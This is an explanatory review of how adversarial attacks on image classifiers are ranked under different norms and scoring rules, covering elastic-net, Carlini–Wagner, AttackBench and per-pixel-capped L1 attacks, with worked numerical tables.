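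Scores also don't carry over reliably from one study to another. In RAID, an LPIPS of 0.24 goes with an SSIM of 0.63, but for one attack in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, the same LPIPS goes with an SSIM of about 0.96. On CIFAR-10, Jordan and colleagues' noise of up to 8 levels had an LPIPS of only about 0.003, less than a twentieth of Khanmohammadi and colleagues' score at the same limit. Image size, the network inside LPIPS and the type of attack can all change the score. Reference distortions such as JPEG compression are therefore most informative when researchers apply them to the same pictures as the attack and score both with the same software.

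## Why does the ranking of attacks depend on the norm?

Most well-known attacks minimise one norm. They usually beat other attacks in that norm and lose to them in the rest, so the ranking can change with the norm a paper reports. Even within one norm, the ranking can depend on how distances are scored. The usual scores are the success rate within a fixed distance limit and the mean or median of the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds.

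### One norm, three winners

Suppose three attacks on the same five images need these L2 distances, where a dash means the attack never succeeded. For the median, a failure counts as a larger distance than any success.

| Attack | Distance on images 1 to 5 | Mean of successes | Median | Success at 0.25 | Success at 0.5 | Success at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
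| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, –, – | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Attack B has the lowest mean, although it needs a larger change than A on every image where it succeeds. B fails on the two hardest images, so they don't count towards its mean. A succeeds on them with changes of 1.0 and 1.3, which raise its mean. On the three images where both succeed, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5.

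A and C succeed on every image, so this bias doesn't affect them, but their success curves cross. C is ahead at a budget of 0.25, A at 0.5 and C again at 1.2. C also has the lower mean, but A has the lower median. A would appear to be the stronger attack in a paper that tested only at 0.5, and C would in one that reported means.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) points out that the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Like the success rate at one budget, it doesn't show whether an attack succeeds on the remaining images at larger budgets or never does. If A had failed on images 4 and 5, its median would still be 0.5.

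### The elastic-net attack and its rivals

Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack shows how the choice of norm changes which attack ranks first. The attack uses the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective when its L1 weight, β, is 0, and increasing β alone shifts that objective towards L1.

The norm also affects which image an attack reports after the search, since a single run usually produces many altered images that fool the classifier. Chen and colleagues tried selecting the image with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² and selecting the one with the lowest L1. They set β to 0.001 for their main comparison because, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this value lowered L1 a good deal without raising L2 and L∞ much.

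The table gives their average distortions from 2017 for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. The elastic-net rows use the L1 rule. All three attacks succeeded on every image, so the averages cover the same images.

| Images | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Elastic-net | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.768 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.514 |
| MNIST | Basic iterative method, L∞ | 71.4 | 3.47 | 0.227 |
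| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 13.6 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative method, L∞ | 33.3 | 0.680 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | Elastic-net | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 232 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | Basic iterative method, L∞ | 864 | 2.08 | 0.010 |

Each attack has the lowest distortion in its own norm on all three sets of images. The differences are largest on ImageNet, where the elastic-net attack has less than a fifth of the Carlini–Wagner attack's L1 but more than twice its L2 and nearly ten times its L∞.

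The budgets that later became standard for CIFAR-10 are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 (0.031) in L∞. In the CIFAR-10 rows, the elastic-net attack's average distortion is within only the L1 budget, the Carlini–Wagner attack's is within only the L2 budget, and the basic iterative method's is within only the L∞ budget. A tester who counted successes at one of these budgets would probably have ranked the attack designed for that norm first.

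Chen and colleagues noted that their attack reached 100% success despite its large L2 and L∞ distortions, and concluded that those two norms are insufficient for evaluating robustness. The conclusion may be right, but the 100% success rate is weak evidence for it, because an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image, like this one, should always succeed eventually.

An attack can also rank first in a norm partly because its optimiser is better at finding small perturbations. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack had an average L2 of 1.97, slightly below the 2.00 of the elastic-net attack with the first selection rule. When the researchers instead counted the hardest wrong label for each image, the order reversed, with 2.64 for Carlini–Wagner and 2.58 for elastic-net. At β = 0 the two attacks minimise the same objective, yet the elastic-net attack's average L2 on these hardest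 labels was 2.51, about 5% below the Carlini–Wagner figure.

A larger β doesn't always lower L1 either. On CIFAR-10, with the L1 rule, the average L1 fell from 6.1 at β = 0.001 to 5.2 at 0.005, then rose to 6.6 at 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking of the perturbation at each step.

### Averages over different images

The same study contains a real example of the averaging bias that made attack B look better. On ImageNet, the L1 version of the one-step fast gradient method had the lowest average L2 and L∞ of all the attacks, 0.187 and 0.007. It succeeded on 1% of 100 photographs, so each "average" comes from a single picture. The L2 version also succeeded on 1%, with an L2 of 6.82, about 36 times as high. Chen and colleagues dismissed the one-step methods because they rarely succeeded, and averages reported with a 1% success rate would mislead few readers.

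The bias is harder to notice when an attack succeeds most of the time. The basic iterative method also has L1 and L2 versions, and on ImageNet the L1 version appears to do better in every norm.

| Version | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 77% | 526 | 1.61 | 0.054 |
| L2 | 100% | 774 | 2.36 | 0.086 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both versions succeeded on every image, the L2 version had slightly lower distortion in all three norms. The reversal is probably due to the budgets the researchers searched, which went up to 1,000 for L1 and 10 for L2. On these photographs, the perturbations had an L1 about 330 times their L2, so the L1 version was limited to an L2 of about 3, while the L2 version could reach 10.

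The L1 version probably appears better because its limit of 1,000 kept it from reaching the L1 distortion that the hard photographs required. A rough calculation supports this. If the L2 version needed an average L1 of 526 on the 77 photographs where the L1 version succeeded, it must have needed about 1,600 on the other 23 to average 774 overall.

### Equal L∞ on a defended MNIST model

The Madry Lab trained an MNIST classifier to resist L∞ attacks, using digits attacked with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and held a public competition to break it under the same limit. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017), two of the elastic-net researchers, argued that this limit ruled out attacks designed for other norms, and they tried the elastic-net attack on the classifier without the limit.

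They built the altered digits on three undefended networks and then tested them on the defended one, which makes these transfer attacks. The elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner attacks have a confidence setting, κ, that sets the minimum margin by which the wrong label must win on the undefended networks. Raising κ generally makes an example more likely to fool another network, up to a point, but it also increases the distortion. The table shows some of the results for attacks that could aim at any wrong label.

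| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |

Sharma and Chen visually compared the attacks in the first two rows, which have the same average L∞. They judged the elastic-net digits much less distorted and concluded that L∞ should not be the only measure of visual distortion. They inspected sample digits themselves and did not test other observers. Other viewers would probably agree that the elastic-net digits look less distorted, because projected gradient descent made about 14 times as much total change, and the average L2 values correspond to PSNRs of about 6.5 dB for its digits and 20.5 dB for the elastic-net ones.

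The two attacks in that comparison differ greatly in strength, because the elastic-net version failed on 60% of the digits. It is fairer to compare projected gradient descent with the elastic-net attack at κ = 50, which succeeded almost as often. At that setting, the elastic-net attack still has about a fifth of the L1 and less than half the L2, but its L∞ is higher, at 1.00 against 0.80. Its smaller total change therefore doesn't come only from a lower success rate.

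This comparison is somewhat unfair to projected gradient descent. Sharma and Chen tried budgets for it in steps of 0.1 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. They would have reported 0.8 even if 0.7 had given a success rate of 99.8%, so perhaps the attack could have succeeded nearly as often with a smaller change.

A budget of 0.8 also raises doubts about the success rate. An L∞ limit of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Sharma and Chen observed that projected gradient descent seemed to turn one of their 1s into a 3 at large budgets, though the image was too distorted to be sure. Some of the 99.9% may therefore be images that no longer showed their original digit. The defence's claimed robustness extended only to 0.3, so neither attack at 0.8 disproves that claim.

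### What each match leaves free

Sharma and Chen's comparison favours the sparse elastic-net attack partly because it holds L∞ fixed, which lets a diffuse attack such as projected gradient descent make the largest allowed change almost everywhere. If the researchers had held L1 fixed at 19.2 instead, projected gradient descent would have had to shrink its changes about 14-fold, to a maximum of about 0.06, or 14 levels. The elastic-net attack could still have changed single pixels by 0.8, or 204 levels. The diffuse attack would have been far fainter, but it would almost certainly have failed, since it didn't fool the defended model even at 0.3.

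An invented example shows the effect of choosing which norm to match, separately from the strength of the attacks. A sparse perturbation changes 50 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 each. A diffuse perturbation changes all 784 pixels equally, by an amount chosen to match the sparse one's L∞, L2 or L1 norm. The last column gives the 3.3-norm because two equally visible changes to the panda photograph had equal norms at that exponent in Sen and colleagues' experiment.

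| Perturbation | Change per pixel (levels) | L1 | L2 | 3.3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 77 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Diffuse, same L∞ | 77 | 235 | 8.4 | 2.26 |
| Diffuse, same L2 | 19 | 59 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| Diffuse, same L1 | 4.9 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

If the 3.3-norm is a fair guide to visibility, the diffuse perturbation is more visible than the sparse one at equal L∞, but the sparse one is more visible at equal L2 and much more visible at equal L1. The exponent 3.3 comes from one pair of changes to a photograph, so it may not suit MNIST digits. However, for any exponent between 1 and infinity, the diffuse perturbation would still be more visible at equal L∞ and the sparse one at equal L1. The choice of exponent only affects which is more visible at equal L2.

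The size of the advantage depends on how many pixels each perturbation changes. Assume the sparse perturbation changes k pixels equally and the diffuse one changes all d pixels equally. If both have the same L∞ norm, the diffuse perturbation's total change is d/k times as large. If both have the same L1 norm, each single change in the sparse perturbation is d/k times as large. Here d/k is 784/50, or about 16. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph with 50 altered values, it would be about 3,000. An L1 budget can also be combined with a cap on each single change, as Shirian and colleagues studied, which limits how much the sparse attack can concentrate its changes.

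Comparing attacks at the same setting instead of the same norm can also mislead. Sharma and Chen reported that the elastic-net attack succeeded more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack at every κ. At κ = 10 it succeeded 39.9% of the time, compared with 4.9% for Carlini–Wagner, but its average L2 distortion was also higher, at 2.64 compared with 1.70. Using the same κ gives both attacks the same margin on the undefended networks, but it does not control how much each attack changes the image.

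### Equal success

Another option is to give each attack the budget it needs to reach the same success rate, and then compare the distortion. Dai and colleagues recommend this for transfer attacks on ImageNet photographs, where an equal L∞ budget tends to give weak attacks better image-quality scores. At 16/255, projected gradient descent scored better than OPS on both LPIPS (0.155 against 0.293) and PSNR (28.6 dB against 26.2 dB), but it succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 96% for OPS.

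When Dai and colleagues varied the L∞ budget from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks reached 32% success at much smaller budgets than projected gradient descent, and at that success rate they scored better on the quality measures. This reversed the ranking at equal L∞ budgets, where projected gradient descent had produced cleaner images. The comparison at equal success is persuasive for choosing an attack, because someone who needs a particular success rate would not pick an attack that has to add more distortion to reach it. But the researchers used computed quality scores and acknowledge that these don't replace a study with people.

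Their success rate is an average over the network used to build the perturbations and seven others that the attack had no access to. If projected gradient descent always fooled the first network, its average success on the other seven was only about 22%. Comparing attacks at an average success rate of 32% is therefore partly a comparison of how well they fool the network used to build them.

Comparing attacks at a single success rate can miss a change in their ranking, just as comparing them at a single budget can. In the invented example, attack C needs a smaller budget than A to reach 40% success (0.2 against 0.4), but a larger one to reach 60% (0.6 against 0.5). Dai and colleagues deal with this by plotting success against quality over the whole range of budgets.

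They also found an exception to the pattern that attacks do best in the norm they minimise. They added a penalty on L1, L2 or L∞ to the same attack, with the L∞ budget fixed at 16/255. The L2 penalty gave the lowest average PSNR of the three, 28.35 dB, which means the most L2 distortion. The L∞ penalty gave the highest, 29.48 dB. This shows that an attack's stated norm is not a reliable guide to its measured distortion. It doesn't show that penalising L2 is generally a poor way to reduce L2 distortion, because a penalty's strength isn't comparable from one norm to another.

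### Which images the testers choose

Attack scores also depend on which images are tested. Ozbulak and colleagues started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They drew 1,000 at random, calculated the attack results for that sample, and repeated this 10,000 times. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the most and least favourable samples, while average L2 differed by up to 1.01 and average L∞ by up to 0.03, or 8 levels.

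These are the extremes of 10,000 samples, so two papers that each drew 1,000 photographs would usually differ by much less. But Chen and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet photographs, and an average varies by chance about three times as much with 100 images as with 1,000.

Some photographs are easy to attack by any method. About half of the 19,025 changed label on at least one network after ordinary noise or a contrast change of at most 38 levels. Attacks also tended to need less L2 distortion when a network gave its two most probable labels similar probabilities (correlation −0.64 for projected gradient descent). Ozbulak and colleagues left out photographs where the ratio of these probabilities was unusually high or low, which reduced the largest differences between samples to 7.6 points in success, 0.71 in L2 and 0.01 in L∞.

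Running every attack on the same photographs removes most of this problem for a ranking, since an easy set helps all of them. It doesn't help if the paper averages distortion only over successes, because the average for an attack that fails on the hard photographs covers only the easier ones.

### Rankings within each norm

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, avoids several of these problems. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and ranked them separately for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. For attacks that take a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image, so that these attacks could be compared with minimum-norm attacks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

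Their score uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best known attack on each image brings accuracy to zero. The score is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where both areas run from a budget of 0 to ε₀ and the "best curve" uses the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. An attack that always matches the best distance scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

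The area under an attack's curve equals its average distance over all images, counting failures and distances above ε₀ as ε₀. An attack therefore can't improve its result by failing on hard images. In the invented example, the best distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.1, so ε₀ is 1.1. The areas are 0.66 for A, 0.74 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.58 for the best curve, which gives scores of 0.85 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.96 for C. Attack B, which had the lowest mean distance over its successes, comes last.

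The final ranking averages this score over five models for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which describes the same procedure, explains that using several models keeps the results from fitting one model too closely.

The ranking changes with the norm even when each attack runs in the version designed for that norm. On CIFAR-10, an attack called primal-dual proximal gradient descent ranked first in L1 with a score of 93.2%, fourth in L2 with 91.7%, and fifth in both L∞ and L0, with 90.8% and only 39.3% respectively. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which evaluates robustness with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, also ranks CIFAR-10 results separately for the four norms, and each ranking has a different leader.

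The 2017 results no longer show which attacks are strongest. The elastic-net attack, which had the lowest L1 on every set of images in 2017, came fifth in AttackBench's L1 rankings, with scores of 70% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on ImageNet. Croce and Hein's L1 attack led on ImageNet with 98%, though it took about 14 times as long to run. The Carlini–Wagner attack wasn't among the top five in L2 on either set. AttackBench's limit on computation may explain part of the decline. In 2017 both attacks used 9,000 gradient calculations per image, several times what AttackBench allows, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the Carlini–Wagner search to stay within the limit.

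An attack's implementation can affect its score more than the choice of attack does. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Croce and Hein's attack scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to one setting in ART, which restarted the attack from five random points instead of one and used up the allowed passes before the search reached the smaller budgets. The elastic-net attack also did worse in ART, scoring 53.3% with a success rate of 85.2%, even though it had no distortion limit.

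## How much of an L1 attack's success needs large changes to a few pixels?

L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes, often moving a few coordinates by a large part of the full range. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested whether these large changes are necessary for the attacks to succeed or occur only because an L1 budget allows them. They capped the change to each coordinate while keeping the L1 budget the same.

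### Adding a cap to the budget

A capped perturbation has to satisfy

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,

where B is the L1 budget and c is the cap. At c = 1 the cap has no effect, since no coordinate can move by more than 1 anyway. Under a smaller cap, an attack that spends its whole budget has to change at least B/c coordinates. With B = 20 and c = 4/255, that is 1,275 coordinates instead of 20.

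A cap on the change to each pixel weakens the attack more when the gradient falls off quickly after its largest few coordinates. In the earlier four-coordinate example, with gradient (5, 3, 1, 1) and an L1 budget of 1.0, the best perturbation was (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), which raised the loss by 3.8. With a cap of 0.3, the best is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which raises it by 2.8. If the gradient were (5, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7) instead, the same two perturbations would raise the loss by 4.94 and 4.88, so the cap would make almost no difference.

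Shirian and colleagues applied the cap to three attacks: Croce and Hein's L1 attack, SLIDE, and a minimum-norm attack called FMN. They kept each attack's objective and search rules and changed only the projection after each step. The new projection applies soft thresholding, then cuts off each change at the cap or the pixel limit, whichever comes first. The threshold λ is set so that the result fits the L1 budget. They tried caps (c) of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels, as well as no cap.

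For each attack and model, they looked for the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. The table lists these caps, in levels, for six ordinary models. The L1 budget was 4 on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and the other models are convolutional networks.

| Images | Model | Croce–Hein | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
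| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

No combination needed a cap above 32 levels. Across all 18 combinations, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. The 97% partly reflects the method, because the researchers chose caps that kept at least 95% of the success. The tightness of the caps is more informative. On ResNet-50, for example, Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 89.0% of correctly classified photographs without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4 levels.

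The last few per cent of success depend more on large changes. The median cap is 8 levels under both the 90% and 95% criteria, but 32 under the 99% criterion, where five of the 18 combinations need a cap of 64.

Ordinary models are also very easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, the uncapped Croce–Hein attack succeeded about 96% of the time with an L1 of 4, a third of the usual budget. A capped attack can therefore raise the loss by less than an uncapped one and still change the label. Consistent with this, when Shirian and colleagues doubled the L1 budget from 2 to 4 on the CIFAR sets and from 10 to 20 on ImageNet, the selected cap became tighter in ten combinations and stayed the same in the other eight.

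SLIDE's looser caps on CIFAR may have more to do with its search than with the models. SLIDE changes the top 1% of coordinates at each step, which is about 31 on a CIFAR image. Reaching an L1 distortion of 4 under a cap of 8 levels takes at least 128 coordinates, so SLIDE needs several steps to change that many. On ImageNet it changes about 1,500 coordinates per step, more than the 638 it needs to reach an L1 distortion of 20 under the same cap.

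### The same L1, spread differently

Shirian and colleagues tested whether capped attacks have smaller peaks only because they use less of their L1 budget. For each image where a capped attack succeeded, they measured the perturbation's L1 norm and gave the uncapped attack exactly that budget. The uncapped attacks still succeeded on at least 97% of these images, and their perturbations were still far more concentrated. On ResNet-50, the cap lowered the median largest change in Croce and Hein's attack from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770 coordinates.

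L2 equals L1/√S, where S is the effective support. The table shows the results for an L1 of 20 on a 224-by-224 photograph, using the medians from the matched comparison.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Largest change (levels) | Effective support | L2 | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce–Hein, uncapped | 117 | 215 | 1.36 | 49.1 |
| Croce–Hein, cap of 4 levels | 4 | 1,770 | 0.48 | 58.2 |
| SLIDE, uncapped | 39 | 502 | 0.89 | 52.8 |
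| SLIDE, cap of 8 levels | 8 | 981 | 0.64 | 55.7 |

The cap lowers the mean squared change of Croce and Hein's attack about eightfold, which raises PSNR by 9 dB at the same L1. With a cap of c, each squared change is at most c times its absolute value, so L2² cannot exceed c·L1 for any image. With an L1 of 20 and a cap of 4 levels, L2 is at most 0.56 and PSNR is at least 56.8 dB. Without the cap, PSNR could be as low as 38.8 dB.

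Median LPIPS and DISTS over successful attacks also improved for all three attacks on ResNet-50. These medians come from a separate comparison that used the caps from the first table.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce–Hein | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

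The cap reduced LPIPS by 68% for Croce and Hein's attack, 26% for SLIDE and 38% for FMN. Both measures also fell on photographs where the capped and uncapped versions both succeeded, so the reductions are not a side effect of losing the hardest photographs. But choosing a different attack could matter as much as adding a cap. Uncapped FMN had a lower LPIPS than the capped Croce–Hein attack (0.0041 against 0.0049) and succeeded more often. FMN searches for the smallest perturbation that works, while Croce and Hein's attack keeps raising the loss within its budget.

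All these LPIPS scores are low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' near-lossless JPEG compression scored 0.006, though on different pictures. LPIPS also tends to understate changes confined to a few pixels. Shirian and colleagues ran no test with observers and claim only that the measured distance is lower. Across all their ResNet-50 results, the largest single change had a rank correlation of 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS, so it doesn't predict either score well.

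### Clipping afterwards

The simpler method of running an ordinary L1 attack and then reducing any larger changes to the cap worked badly on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a cap of 16 levels.

| Attack | Clipped after the search | Capped during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Croce–Hein | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Clipping reduces the largest changes without adding the removed amount to other coordinates. In the four-coordinate example, clipping (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) to a cap of 0.3 gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0), which leaves 0.3 of the L1 budget unused. A search under the cap puts this unused amount into the third and fourth coordinates.

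Clipping probably weakens FMN most because its perturbations are only just large enough to change the label, so removing almost any part of one restores the original label. Croce and Hein's attack usually makes larger perturbations than it needs, so some of them still change the label after clipping. A tester who saw only the clipped results would wrongly conclude that L1 attacks depend on large changes.

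### Why success sometimes rose under a tighter cap

On ViT-B/16, Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 63.5% of photographs without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. Every perturbation that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some perturbations that would have succeeded.

Shirian and colleagues' general explanation is that the cap changes the region the attack searches, and that a search with limited steps may do better in the smaller region. One likely reason is that the gradient accurately approximates the network's response only for small changes. A cap keeps each change closer to the range where the approximation holds, while an uncapped step can push a few coordinates well outside it.

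They tested the effect of more searching on 700 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. After one run, Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 88.7% without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64 levels. After five runs, keeping the result with the highest loss for each photograph, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%. The gap halved, which supports the explanation, but did not close. On 18 photographs, only the capped attack succeeded, although the uncapped attack could have used the same perturbations. FMN showed a similar gap even after 500 steps instead of the usual 100, succeeding on 90.3% without a cap and 95.0% with one.

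These missed perturbations make some caps appear to reduce the attack's success less than they do. For Croce and Hein's attack on ViT-B/16, the selected cap is 4 levels, which gave a success rate of 67.25%. That is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found at any cap. If Shirian and colleagues had compared each cap with the best known result, 4 levels would have failed the 95% criterion.

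The uncapped SLIDE baseline used the attack's original projection, which can leave part of the L1 budget unused, while the capped versions used the exact projection. Some of the success that SLIDE kept under a cap may therefore come from the better projection.

The baselines on CIFAR-10 look sounder. On 1,000 images, the L1 version of AutoAttack succeeded 98.5% of the time, the uncapped Croce–Hein attack 96.2%, and FMN 95.7%. Running the Croce–Hein attack five times instead of once didn't overturn the result there either. Its success rate rose to 98.1% uncapped and 93.9% when capped at 16 levels, so the capped attack still kept 95.8% of the uncapped attack's success.

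### Models trained to resist attacks

The tightest cap that kept 95% of uncapped success varied much more on models trained with attacked images. The table gives these caps in levels, again for L1 budgets of 4 and 20.

| Images | Attacks used in training | Croce–Hein | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 32 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | no cap | 64 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | no cap | 4 |

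"No cap" means that Croce and Hein's attack lost more than 5% of its successes even with a cap of 64 levels. This makes sense for models trained against L∞ attacks. A tight cap keeps the perturbation's L∞ small, so the attacker is limited to the kind of changes the model has learned to resist and can't make the large local changes that the training didn't cover.

SLIDE's cap of 4 levels on ImageNet is limited evidence against this, because SLIDE was a weak attack on that model. It succeeded on 44 of 731 photographs (6.0%), while Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 20.8%. With only 44 successes, two or three photographs can decide whether a cap meets the 95% criterion. The perturbations SLIDE found evidently didn't need large changes, but it missed most of the ones Croce and Hein's attack found.

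The counts are larger on CIFAR-10, although success rates were low there too. On the L1-trained model, the Croce–Hein attack succeeded on 8.65% of 8,706 images without a cap and 8.35% with a 32-level cap. On the model trained against all three norms, the 64-level cap lowered the median largest change by only 9% for the Croce–Hein attack and 1% for SLIDE. A 32-level cap eliminated more than 5% of each attack's successes, so some successes on this model depended on changes larger than 32 levels.

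### Norms between L1 and L2

An attacker can also make the changes less concentrated in a few pixels by using an Lp norm with p between 1 and 2. For a linear score with gradient (5, 3, 1, 1) and no limits on individual pixels, the best perturbation becomes steadily less concentrated as p rises.

| p | Share of the total change in the first coordinate | Effective support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
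| 1.3 | 84% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.8 |

An attack with a cap on each coordinate's change alters the coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts until the budget runs out, whereas an attack under an intermediate norm makes smaller changes to coordinates with smaller gradients.

In their February 2026 comparison of norms from p = 1 to p = 2, Duhme and colleagues set each norm's budget so that all the attacks reduced accuracy by the same proportion. Shirian and colleagues' matched comparison equalises the attacks' effect only approximately.

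They scored each perturbation for sparsity using the Hoyer measure and the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. They also devised three measures of smoothness. Two measure how much the perturbation changes when it is blurred by increasing amounts, since a smooth pattern changes little. The third measures the error in predicting each pixel from the values and slopes around it.

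Smoothness rose with p but levelled off at a p of about 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Duhme and colleagues therefore concluded that a p between 1.3 and 1.5 balances the two best. The best p averaged about 1.3 for convolutional networks. For transformers it varied more but was usually 1.4 to 1.5. Training on attacked images generally raised the best p, in one transformer from 1.3 to 1.7.

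The search algorithm also affected sparsity. For most models, the pixel counts show that Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), the algorithm used for every p above 1, gave sparser perturbations at p = 1.01 than Croce and Hein's attack gave at p = 1. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper agrees with the counts.

The change of algorithm can explain a jump in sparsity between p = 1 and p = 1.01, but not the rise from 1.01 to the peak near 1.3, because AFW produced both of those results. The rise may come from how AFW works. Each step moves the perturbation part of the way towards a target, which is the best perturbation for the current gradient, so the final perturbation is a weighted average of many targets. Near p = 1, each target concentrates on a few coordinates, but those coordinates can differ from step to step, and the average then covers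 them all.

The 1.3-to-1.5 range also depends on how much weight each property gets. Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 over the values of p they tried, so a property that hardly varied counted as much as one that varied greatly. They did not ask observers whether the resulting perturbations were harder to see.

Smoothness may not even be desirable for this purpose. People see coarse patterns of a few cycles per degree more easily than fine grain, so smoothing pixel-sized noise can make it more visible. Very broad, gradual changes are also harder to see than these coarse patterns, but a smoothness score doesn't separate the cases because it doesn't account for viewing distance.

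### Are sparse changes harder to see?

Duhme and colleagues count sparsity as an advantage because researchers commonly associate changes to few pixels with invisibility. Some examples in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) support this. In pictures altered by SparseFool, an attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible, the changes were invisible or easy to ignore when very few pixels had changed, and became more noticeable as the number grew.

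In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, however, Croce and Hein (2019) described a sparse attack as clearly visible even though it altered only 0.04% of the pixels in a photograph, which would be about 20 pixels at 224 by 224. The likely reason, given in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021), is that an attack with no limit on the size of each change can give a pixel a completely different colour from its neighbours.

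The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they hold different things fixed. When each altered pixel may change by a large amount, altering fewer pixels reduces the total change, and the picture should look better. When an L1 budget fixes the total, altering fewer pixels means changing each one more, which makes the change more visible at the exponents of 3 to 4 that To and colleagues cite.

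Sen and colleagues' panda thresholds allow a rough estimate of whether people would notice a perturbation with an L1 of 20 on ImageNet. People noticed both the scattered pixels and the attack noise when the 3.3-norm reached about 175 levels. An uncapped perturbation with an L1 of 20 and an effective support of 215 has a 3.3-norm of at least 121 levels. With a cap of 4 levels, the 3.3-norm is at most 35. The capped perturbation would be far below the threshold, while the uncapped one could be near or above it. The thresholds come from a single photograph of a different size, so only the large gap between 35 and 121 deserves much weight.

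The same exponents count against Duhme and colleagues' preferred range of p = 1.3 to 1.5, which concentrates the change more than L2 does. An attacker who wanted the smallest 3.3-norm for a given rise in the loss would use p = 3.3, which spreads the change more evenly than L2. The experiment stopped at p = 2, so it could not have found a better value above that.

Capping the change to each pixel hides a small L1 distortion well, but if the L1 budget grows, many faint changes can together become visible. To match the performance of their six observers on a high-contrast striped pattern, Meese and Summers needed a model that added up contrast over a region at least seven cycles of the stripes wide.

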